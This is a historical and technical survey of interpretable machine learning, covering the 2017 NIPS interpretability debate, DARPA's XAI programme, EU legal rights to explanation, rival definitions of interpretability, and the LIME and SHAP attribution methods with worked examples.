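The community's best-known argument took place at a NIPS symposium in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft among the organisers. NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* announced a moderated debate. Caruana and Simard argued that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University and Yann LeCun argued against them. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had helped develop the neural networks that now dominated image recognition.

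LeCun mainly argued that people should judge a system by testing it. A reader of *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, summarised the exchange in a comment. LeCun compared models to drugs, which researchers test first on animals and then on people, stopping a trial if too many patients die. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied with the pneumonia model, arguing that people can find some faults in a test only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

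The two men were talking about different kinds of test. A drug trial measures a drug's effect by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on held-out records, which could not have revealed the danger to asthmatic patients because they reflect the old treatment. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice might have revealed it, but some patients could have died in the process. Caruana's example therefore shows that reading a model can be a cheaper and safer way to find a fault than running a trial, but not that a good trial would miss the fault.

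LeCun kept to his position in a later conversation with the cardiologist Eric Topol, reported in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*. He said "testing and clinical trials" were more the answer than explainability. He also thought demands for explanations were often really about whether people would accept a system.

*now andy hear one*, written by a statistician, disagreed with LeCun but argued that how much interpretability matters depends on how easily and safely new data can be collected. A program that plays the board game Go can play as many practice games as its developers like, and a bad move hurts nobody, so interpretability matters little. In medicine, people may die in the course of collecting new data, so doctors and patients need another way to check whether a prediction makes sense.

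*In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017) raised two more objections to relying on tests. The first was that a system with a thousand yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input combinations, far more than anyone could test. The second was that the world changes after the test, partly because people try to outwit any new system. The post was about a related dispute at the same conference over whether AI research needed more theory. David Bau was then a doctoral student and later became a prominent researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

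The first objection would also rule out drug trials, since nobody can test a drug on every possible patient, yet a random sample gives a reliable estimate of how often the drug will fail on similar people. Bau's second objection is more serious, because a sample from last year provides little evidence about cases that did not exist then. Someone who knows a model's rules can work out what it will do in a new situation. This is easy with the two-rule loan model, but a partial explanation of a neural network may leave out what determines its behavior in that situation.

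Adrian Weller, a Cambridge researcher who helped organise the workshops, had already argued in Sydney that transparency is sometimes only a means to an end. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) uses the example of self-driving cars. If a car passed demanding safety tests and accidents were extremely rare, it might make sense to allow it on the road without fully understanding it. Insisting on transparency could delay a system that would save lives.

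Weller also distinguished the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. An explanation that lets a rejected applicant challenge a bank benefits the applicant, but a shop may explain its recommendations to customers so that they buy more. The shop's explanation could still be faithful, since a company might choose whichever of many faithful explanations suits it. A bank could do this by telling applicant 1272 only about the counterfactual that is hardest to achieve.

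Weller cited a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues to show how easily explanations persuade people. Researchers asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. With no reason given, 60% agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, raised it to 93%. These figures are for a small favour, copying five pages. When the researchers had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, so the results may not apply to explanations of something as serious as a refused loan or a diagnosis.

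In another of Weller's examples, accurate information makes everyone worse off. Six cars must cross a small road network by one of two routes, and every road gets slower as more cars use it. At first, three cars take each route, and every journey takes, say, 83 minutes. The drivers then learn of a shortcut between the routes. Each driver chooses the quickest way, the shared roads fill up, and every journey now takes 92 minutes. However, the drivers are learning about a road, not a model's reasoning. Weller also mentions a closer case, in which people who know exactly how a system decides may find ways to cheat it.

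The symposium also launched a competition to build models that were both accurate and explainable. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran it with Google and several universities and supplied the loan records that IBM later used in its tutorial.

### The Pentagon's programme

Much of the money for explanation research came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In 2016, DARPA invited proposals for a programme named Explainable AI, or XAI. The programme funded 11 laboratories and made the term common. Carvalho and colleagues trace the term to an earlier system that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games.

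DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still predicted well. It also wanted users to understand AI systems, manage them effectively and trust them appropriately. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only made soldiers more confident would not count as a success.

The agency planned to measure explanations by their effects on users. David Gunning, who managed the programme, proposed asking users how satisfied they were with the explanations. He also proposed testing whether users could predict what the system would do, whether they did their task better with the explanation, and whether they knew when to trust the system. Systems earned extra credit if users could correct them. These tests were more demanding than counting rules, and they required the laboratories to run experiments with people.

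DARPA's call also contained a chart that showed the most accurate kinds of model as the least explainable. Rudin (2021) called the chart "phony baloney" in a lecture and asked whether it assumed a static dataset and a fixed measure of performance. That assumption matters because people who can read a model often find mistakes in the data. Caruana's team found the missing heart rates this way, and a hospital could have corrected the records and trained a better model.

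The agency's view of the trade-off softened. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, reported some evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance, perhaps because the explanations give it more to learn from. It also reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and an explanation that took too much effort to follow could make their work worse. Explanations tended to be most useful when the AI was wrong. The retrospective concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and task.

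These results support DARPA's decision to use several measures. If the laboratories had only asked people whether they liked the explanations, the programme would have looked more successful than it was.

### A legal right to an explanation

The other outside pressure came from the European Union, which adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The regulation took effect two years later. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, told the New York workshop that it would create a "right to explanation", under which people could ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them.

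Goodman and Flaxman based their argument on two parts of the regulation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions, so that someone could check, for example, whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They expected neural networks to have trouble meeting this standard and saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design better methods.

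In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* that the regulation guaranteed much less. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision after it has been made. The regulation mentions the second kind of explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself. The European Parliament had proposed putting such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

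Wachter and Mittelstadt did want people to get explanations. Later in 2017, with Chris Russell, they proposed counterfactual explanations, partly because a company could provide them without revealing how its model works.

The dispute lasted until 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22. The case concerned an Austrian customer's mobile phone contract, worth about €10 a month, and an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Article 15 gives such a customer a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Goodman and Flaxman had claimed something close to this, though they relied on a looser reading of the text.

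The court also ruled that sending the customer a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step does not count as an explanation, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested that an agency might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly a counterfactual. If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

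The ruling therefore calls for an explanation that is both accurate and understandable, but it doesn't specify how to check its accuracy. Even a true counterfactual may reveal little about the rest of the model, and an agency has to choose among many true ones.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for assessing creditworthiness, to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply even if a human made the final decision. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital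 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Two literatures that rarely met

DARPA and the European court both cared about what an explanation does for the person who receives it. Researchers in human–computer interaction had been testing this for years, but the new community made little use of their work.

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (2018), Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues measured the separation between fields that study explanation. They collected 289 papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them, then used topic models and a citation map to see which groups of researchers cited one another. Some areas were closely connected and others were largely isolated. The machine-learning papers on interpretability had few links to work on how people use explanations.

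In a smaller check with a similar result, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found that few papers on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI drew on what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation. They worried that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves.

Contact between fields, such as invited talks and joint experiments, may not show up in citations. Wallach, who spoke at the first workshop, also co-wrote the Stockholm paper on whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it.

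## Competing definitions of interpretability, 2016–2019

At the New York workshop in 2016, Zachary Lipton complained that researchers had no agreed definition of interpretability. When he tried to work out what they meant by the word, he found that they wanted different things from interpretable models and had different reasons for calling a model interpretable. Over the next three years, other researchers proposed their own definitions, which differ on which models count as interpretable.

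### Five aims and three kinds of transparency

Lipton suggested that people ask for interpretability when a model's score leaves out something they care about. For example, a company wants a hiring program to follow the law as well as find productive employees, but it can't easily turn legality into a number for the program to maximise. Lipton found five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions.

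Trust may mean confidence that a model will perform well. In that case a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust, and nobody would need to interpret it. Trust may also mean that people feel comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where humans also fail, but if it fails on cases that humans find easy, someone should keep checking its output.

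Researchers interested in causality hope that a model's associations will suggest causes that scientists can test by experiment. Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. The pneumonia model would have failed once hospitals acted on its predictions. Credit scores have a similar weakness, because people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without becoming any more able to repay.

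To illustrate informativeness, Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but that would give the student no reasons to combine with their own knowledge. Fair decision-making requires that people be able to contest decisions about them. Lipton thought an explanation would help with this only if it made falsifiable claims and there was a way to change the decision if those claims proved false. He found little published research on this.

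A model can serve one of these aims but not another. The two-rule loan model would help applicant 1272 contest a refusal, but it is not evidence that opening more accounts makes people more likely to repay.

Lipton also separated three kinds of transparency. One of them is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take its inputs and learned parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A decision tree can be very large and still need few steps per prediction. A tree 20 levels deep can contain more than a million questions, but each prediction uses at most 20.

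Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Even parameters that seem intuitive can be misleading. For example, in a model that predicts flu, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

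Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will reach a single best solution, but they had no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Lipton counted text, visualisations, local explanations and comparisons with similar examples among post-hoc explanations. He warned that all of them could mislead, especially if researchers designed them to satisfy people. One team had trained a model to describe a game-playing program's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Its text might sound right without describing how the program chose its moves. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where several journalists and social scientists say that talk of an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" often disguises discrimination.

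Lipton favored none of these meanings over the others, but he asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify one definition and show that the model meets it. He also asked anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it. These requirements would rule out many vague claims, but researchers would still need to know what counts as evidence.

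### Three levels of evidence

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to supply tests for interpretability. They call a system interpretable if it can explain itself, or be presented, "in understandable terms to a human". This definition leaves open what counts as "understandable", so most of the paper is about when people need explanations and how to find out whether an explanation works.

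In "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified. People don't need one from a machine that sorts post by postal code, because its mistakes have no serious consequences, or from a system that prevents aircraft collisions, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested such systems in use. But a bank may want its loan model to be fair without being able to write down everything that fairness requires. It then can't train the model to be fair or measure whether it is, but someone who can see the model's reasons may still notice an unfair one.

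Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. No such calculation would reveal that a program for controlling cholesterol ignores whether patients will take the medicine. Their argument for interpretability depends on people recognising a fault when they see it, as doctors did when a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk.

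They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Doctors would diagnose patients with the system's explanations, and researchers would compare the results with those of doctors who had explanations written by other people.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which often need no experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.
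- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers calculate a proxy measure, such as the number of rules in a model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim place the word-intrusion test for topic models at the middle level and treat it as a form of predicting the model's output.

Proxies take little effort to measure, and a program can search for the model that scores best on one. But Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers should mainly use a proxy after experiments with people had validated it. They allowed exceptions for early-stage methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Without such experiments, a researcher who shortens a rule list has not shown that people understand it better.

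Earlier proxies, such as Craven and Shavlik's tree size, often did not meet this condition, and even a validated proxy may not work for every purpose. A doctor at a bedside has little time, whereas a scientist may spend days on a model. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know. If students predict a short list's output more accurately than a long list's, that supports using length as a proxy for how well students predict outputs, but it does not show that doctors with the short list will treat patients better.

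### A definition that does not require a human

Researchers at IBM took the opposite approach and removed the human from the definition. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, a paper that they first circulated in 2017, defined interpretability relative to a target model, which may be a person or a simple program. A procedure passes information to the target, and researchers measure whether the target's predictions improve. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

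e(M′) ≤ δ × e(M)

where e(M) is the target's expected error before it receives the information and e(M′) is its error afterwards. A smaller δ is better. If δ has to be greater than 1, the information made the target worse, like a teacher whom the student understands but who teaches the wrong things.

The target must remain the same kind of model throughout. If it is linear, the procedure may change its weights or choose which features it uses. But the model still can't represent two features that matter only in combination, because it is a weighted sum of separate features.

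In one example, a simple model predicted people's medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses, with an average error of 103.64% of the mean cost. A complex model with 264 finer groups had an error of 96.52%. Adding 19 of the finer groups to the simple model reduced its error to 95.83%, slightly below the complex model's. This made δ 95.83 / 103.64, or about 0.925.

The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which relies on the human judgment it was supposed to replace. Adding 19 features makes the target more complex, and Dhurandhar and colleagues justified this by saying that experts would still find the model interpretable.

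The score also depends on how much the target knew beforehand. In one case, an engineer used a short list of rules to find a fault in a semiconductor factory, which cut the share of unusable wafers from 20% to 19% and gives a δ of 0.95. In another, students diagnosed 97% of cases correctly with one set of rules. Dhurandhar and colleagues assumed that guessing would have given 50%, so errors fell from 50% to 3% and δ was 0.06. This difference doesn't show that the students' rules were much better explanations, because the engineer began with a process that mostly worked. Even a one-point improvement there was worth a great deal of money.

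A more serious problem is that the formula does not test whether the information is true of the model it came from. In its most general form, the definition does not even require a complex model, so a useful hint from any source would count as interpretable. δ therefore measures how well the information teaches rather than how faithfully it describes a model.

### Accuracy about the model and about the world

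Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, defined interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They said that researchers should judge the result by three qualities. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Relevancy means that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience cares about.

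An explanation of a model can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can describe a bad model accurately and so be wrong about the world, as Breiman had warned, or it can misdescribe a good model. Post-hoc methods affect only the second kind of error, because they leave the model and its predictions unchanged.

Murdoch and colleagues also asked researchers to check stability. An interpretation is unreliable if a slightly different dataset or choice of model changes it. They discussed a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which the university's initial analysis gave a coefficient of −0.418 for being Asian and not from a low-income family. The effect was no longer significant when an expert for Harvard included certain other variables. The coefficient is easy to read, but reading it does not show which variables belong in the model.

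Their framework covers several kinds of readable model. They call Letham's stroke list simulatable, and Caruana's pneumonia model modular, because a doctor can interpret each graph separately without following the whole calculation. Relevancy is the least precise part of the framework. A patient and a statistician may want different accounts of the same genetic model, and the definition includes no way to measure the insight either of them gains.

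### How people explain things to each other

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) wrote in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. They described this as "the inmates running the asylum", a phrase from a book on software design. They argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

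Miller and colleagues checked a workshop reading list. Of its 17 relevant papers, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one built its method on such research. Of the 14 papers that had a method or model to evaluate, four tested it with people. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the survey was small and, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, accepted proxy studies for methods in early development.

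Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The most important finding was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if they wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

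In the loan example, the apparent reason for applicant 1272's refusal changed depending on the approved applicant used for comparison. On Miller's account, the two comparisons answer different questions, and both answers can be true. The bank has to find out which question the applicant is asking.

Explanations are also selective. An event may have countless causes, but people mention one or two, often favouring abnormal events or human actions. Explanations are social too, because speakers adapt them to what the listener already knows. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture as a spider instead of a beetle because the animal has eight legs. The user then asks why it isn't an octopus, which a fixed list of feature scores could not explain, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods.

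Miller also concluded that citing causes is more effective than citing probabilities. A loan applicant may not be satisfied to hear that most people with similar records failed to repay, unless the bank can say why they failed.

Later researchers put some of these findings into practice. According to the review *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Miller's point about contrast inspired much of the work on counterfactual explanations. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) designed a method that measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, for example, its weight of evidence is log 2. To cover all the alternatives without presenting them at once, the method can rule them out in stages, first explaining why a disease is viral and not bacterial,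 then why it is a particular viral disease.

Miller's evidence concerns the explanations people give and accept, which are not always true. In one experiment he and his colleagues cite, people disproportionately preferred simpler explanations, even over more likely ones. A designer who followed that preference could make explanations more plausible but less faithful. The case for contrastive explanations is stronger, because a contrastive question can have a correct answer that a program can look for in the model.

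### Three models, different rankings

Suppose a bank has three equally accurate loan models. One is a linear model that multiplies 5,000 features of each applicant by their weights and adds the results. Another is a decision tree of depth four, with at most 15 questions, of which each applicant answers no more than four. The third is the small neural network from IBM's tutorial, with 262 trained parameters.

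| Standard | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a prediction by hand | Tree | Network | Linear model |
| Each part has an intuitive meaning | Tree and linear model (tied) | – | Network |
| Guarantees about training | Linear model | Tree | Network |
| Helping a much smaller linear model (a possible result) | Linear model | Network | Tree |

If each trained number takes ten seconds to work through, a person needs about 14 hours to follow one prediction by the linear model, about 45 minutes for the network, and under a minute for the tree. This supports Lipton's claim that no type of model is interpretable in itself. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on the website KDnuggets in 2015, had already questioned whether large linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. But following the network's arithmetic would teach a loan officer very little about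 why it refused someone, so a model can do well on this test even if nobody understands it.

The network comes last on decomposability because its intermediate sums have no obvious meaning, while each weight in the linear model belongs to a named feature. But Lipton noted that linear models often need heavily processed features to match a network's accuracy. If the 5,000 features were processed this way, the linear model would lose its advantage.

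The ranking for training assumes that the linear model has a single best set of weights, either because the bank has enough data or because it adds a suitable penalty. Ordinary tree-learning programs are easy to follow, but they pick one question at a time and may miss the best tree.

The last row ranks the models by Dhurandhar's definition, with a linear model of perhaps 20 features as the target. The large linear model could show which features to include in the target, and the network's confidence in each prediction could show which training cases to treat as doubtful. The tree may help least if its predictions depend on combinations of features. This order is a guess until someone measures δ, and the tree might well come first if the target were a loan officer.

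The other definitions give no fixed order. Doshi-Velez and Kim would want to test the models on people. For Murdoch and colleagues, the tree and the linear model would probably allow the most accurate descriptions, but their relevance would depend on the audience. To answer a contrastive question with the tree, the bank could start from the question at which two applicants' paths separate. With the linear model, the difference between their scores is

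Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j, and xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the two applicants' values for it. The sum may have 5,000 terms, so somebody has to choose which to mention.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that researchers needed the concept of interpretability and argued that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Nobody can check whether a formal definition, such as a small number of features, captures the concept, because there is no adequate account of the concept to compare it with.

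Krishnan also argued that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Researchers who treat a lack of interpretability as the problem have assumed one solution and may overlook others. For instance, an investigator could test whether a lender discriminates without interpreting its model, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity.

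Knowing how a model reached its output also does not justify the output. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compared a causal account of a neural network to answering "why?" by describing one's neurons. The same problem applies to a readable model. The two loan rules show exactly why the bank refused applicant 1272, but the bank would need evidence about repayment to justify setting the limit at 75. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

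In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) found it compelling that other solutions exist but replied that this is no reason to stop defining "interpretability". They argued that neural networks are already explainable, since a complicated explanation is still an explanation, and that interpretation turns one explanation into another that people understand better. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) objected that this doesn't match how computer scientists use the words. Researchers who try to make a model interpretable want to understand the model, and they do not usually have an explanation to simplify.

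Beisbart and Räz also called Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They argued that understanding may be valuable for its own sake. It may also be useful for many purposes, like money, which people save without knowing everything they will spend it on.

This seems to be the best reply, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incompleteness strengthens it. Krishnan's advice to pursue the end directly works well when people know what they are looking for, as with the asthma pattern. But people who can't list every possible fault in advance have a reason to want a general understanding.

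Some machine-learning researchers largely accepted the criticism. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, compared methods of interpretation to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither shows a patient's overall health. They argued that researchers should replace a goal such as "debugging" with a specific question, for example whether a model detects tennis rackets by looking for the people holding them, and check whether a simpler tool would answer it.

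Philosophers have continued to link interpretability to particular purposes. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it may keep them from working in new settings or helping clinicians make good decisions. Discussion continues about how explainability relates to justification, for example in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026).

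### Are several definitions a fault?

Having several definitions is reasonable because people want models for different purposes. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal and a scientist who is looking for causes need different things, so they couldn't both use a single score to choose a model. Beisbart and Räz point out that people may disagree about which aspects of interpretability matter most, but whether someone has addressed a given aspect is still a matter of fact. For example, whether loan officers can predict the tree's decisions doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks that is important.

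It is a mistake, however, to show that a model is interpretable in one sense and then claim the benefits of another. A short rule list may be easy to follow, but that does not show that doctors will make better decisions with it. Researchers would avoid this mistake by following either Lipton's demand for a fixed definition or Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim.

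The definitions also differ on whether an explanation must be true of the model, and this difference is harder to defend. Descriptive accuracy requires it, whereas δ can give a good score to a false explanation. A false explanation may be acceptable for some purposes, such as training a better simple model, but not for an applicant contesting a decision or an engineer looking for a fault, because both would be examining reasons that the model did not use.

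Nobody knows how many definitions of interpretability researchers need. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested finding out by building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and each method's performance on each task in the cells. If a few underlying factors, such as time pressure or the user's expertise, accounted for most of the results, researchers could use them to predict which method would suit a new task. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

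## Explaining any model by scoring its inputs, 2016–2024

Researchers built tools while the definitions were still in dispute. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, explain a single prediction from any model by giving each input a score. LIME's developers justified it by how closely it matched the model near the case in question and by how much it helped the people who used it. SHAP's developers relied mainly on a proof that only one set of scores can satisfy certain conditions.

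### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). While Craven and Shavlik's tree approximated a whole network, LIME approximates a model only near the input being explained, because a model too complicated to summarise may still behave simply near a single case.

Suppose a model has labelled a message from an online discussion group as being about atheism. LIME explains the label in five steps:

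1. List the words in the message.
2. Make several thousand copies of the message, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words.

The explanation is the short list of words and their weights. For a photograph, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words. In both cases it needs only the model's outputs.

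Formally, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the model, G is a set of simple models and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is, so the program looks for a simple model that imitates f well. For weighted sums,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which words it kept, and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is its weight. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at a distance of half σ has a weight of 0.78, while one at twice σ has a weight of only 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, which simply forbids long explanations.

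They acknowledged that if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to x, no weighted sum will describe it well, although the program can measure and report the mismatch. They also acknowledged that the real reason may be impossible to express in terms of the chosen parts. For example, no list of patches will reveal that a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful to a model, the researchers needed models whose reasons they already knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per prediction. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models had used. Nobody could run the same test on a black box, because nobody knows which words it uses.

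The tests with people used a faulty classifier. It sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. When the researchers removed many of these header words and trained another version, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

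People without machine-learning expertise, recruited online, saw explanations for both versions and guessed which would work better in the real world. They were good at picking the right one, even though the worse one was more accurate on held-out messages. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME. Some of the benefit therefore came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. In another test, people marked words that the faulty classifier should ignore. Three rounds of marking and retraining took less than 11 minutes of human work and made the classifier more accurate on the web pages.

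The best-known test of LIME used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

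The researchers knew how the classifier behaved, so they could tell that the explanation was correct, and it reduced the students' trust in an untrustworthy model. However, the same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some may have noticed the snow just by looking a second time. The fault was also easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted it. The experiment doesn't show how often LIME would help people find a fault that nobody had planted.

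### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's scores depend on choices such as σ, which Lundberg and Lee called heuristic in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They wanted scores that followed from stated principles, so they used a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953. Shapley's rule divides a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Lundberg and Lee treated the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

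Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the payoff when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the amount that i contributes when it is added to those features. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that i contributes when the features are added in random order.

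Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt to predict whether people will repay their loans. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, it predicts a 0.2 probability of repayment with neither feature known, 0.4 with only income, 0.5 with only debt, and 0.9 with both. If income comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 0.2. If it comes after debt, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Income's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.3. Debt adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

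Lundberg and Lee stated three conditions that such scores should meet:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting payoff add up to the prediction. Here 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

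Simpler methods can break these conditions. Removing one feature at a time from the full application would give 0.4 to income and 0.5 to debt. These scores add up to 0.9, but the difference to explain is 0.7. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for given payoffs, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet all three conditions. They named their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

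Under this standard, unlike LIME's, an explanation is right because it is the only one that satisfies the conditions. People who accept the same conditions and payoffs must therefore reach the same answer, but none of the conditions concerns what a person wants to know.

The exact calculation needs a payoff for every combination of features, or about 8.4 million payoffs for the 23 features in the IBM loan data, so Lundberg and Lee also developed faster approximations. One, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure but changes the weights. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep most of the input, but Kernel SHAP gives just as much to copies that keep almost nothing, because a Shapley value also depends on what a feature adds when few others are known.

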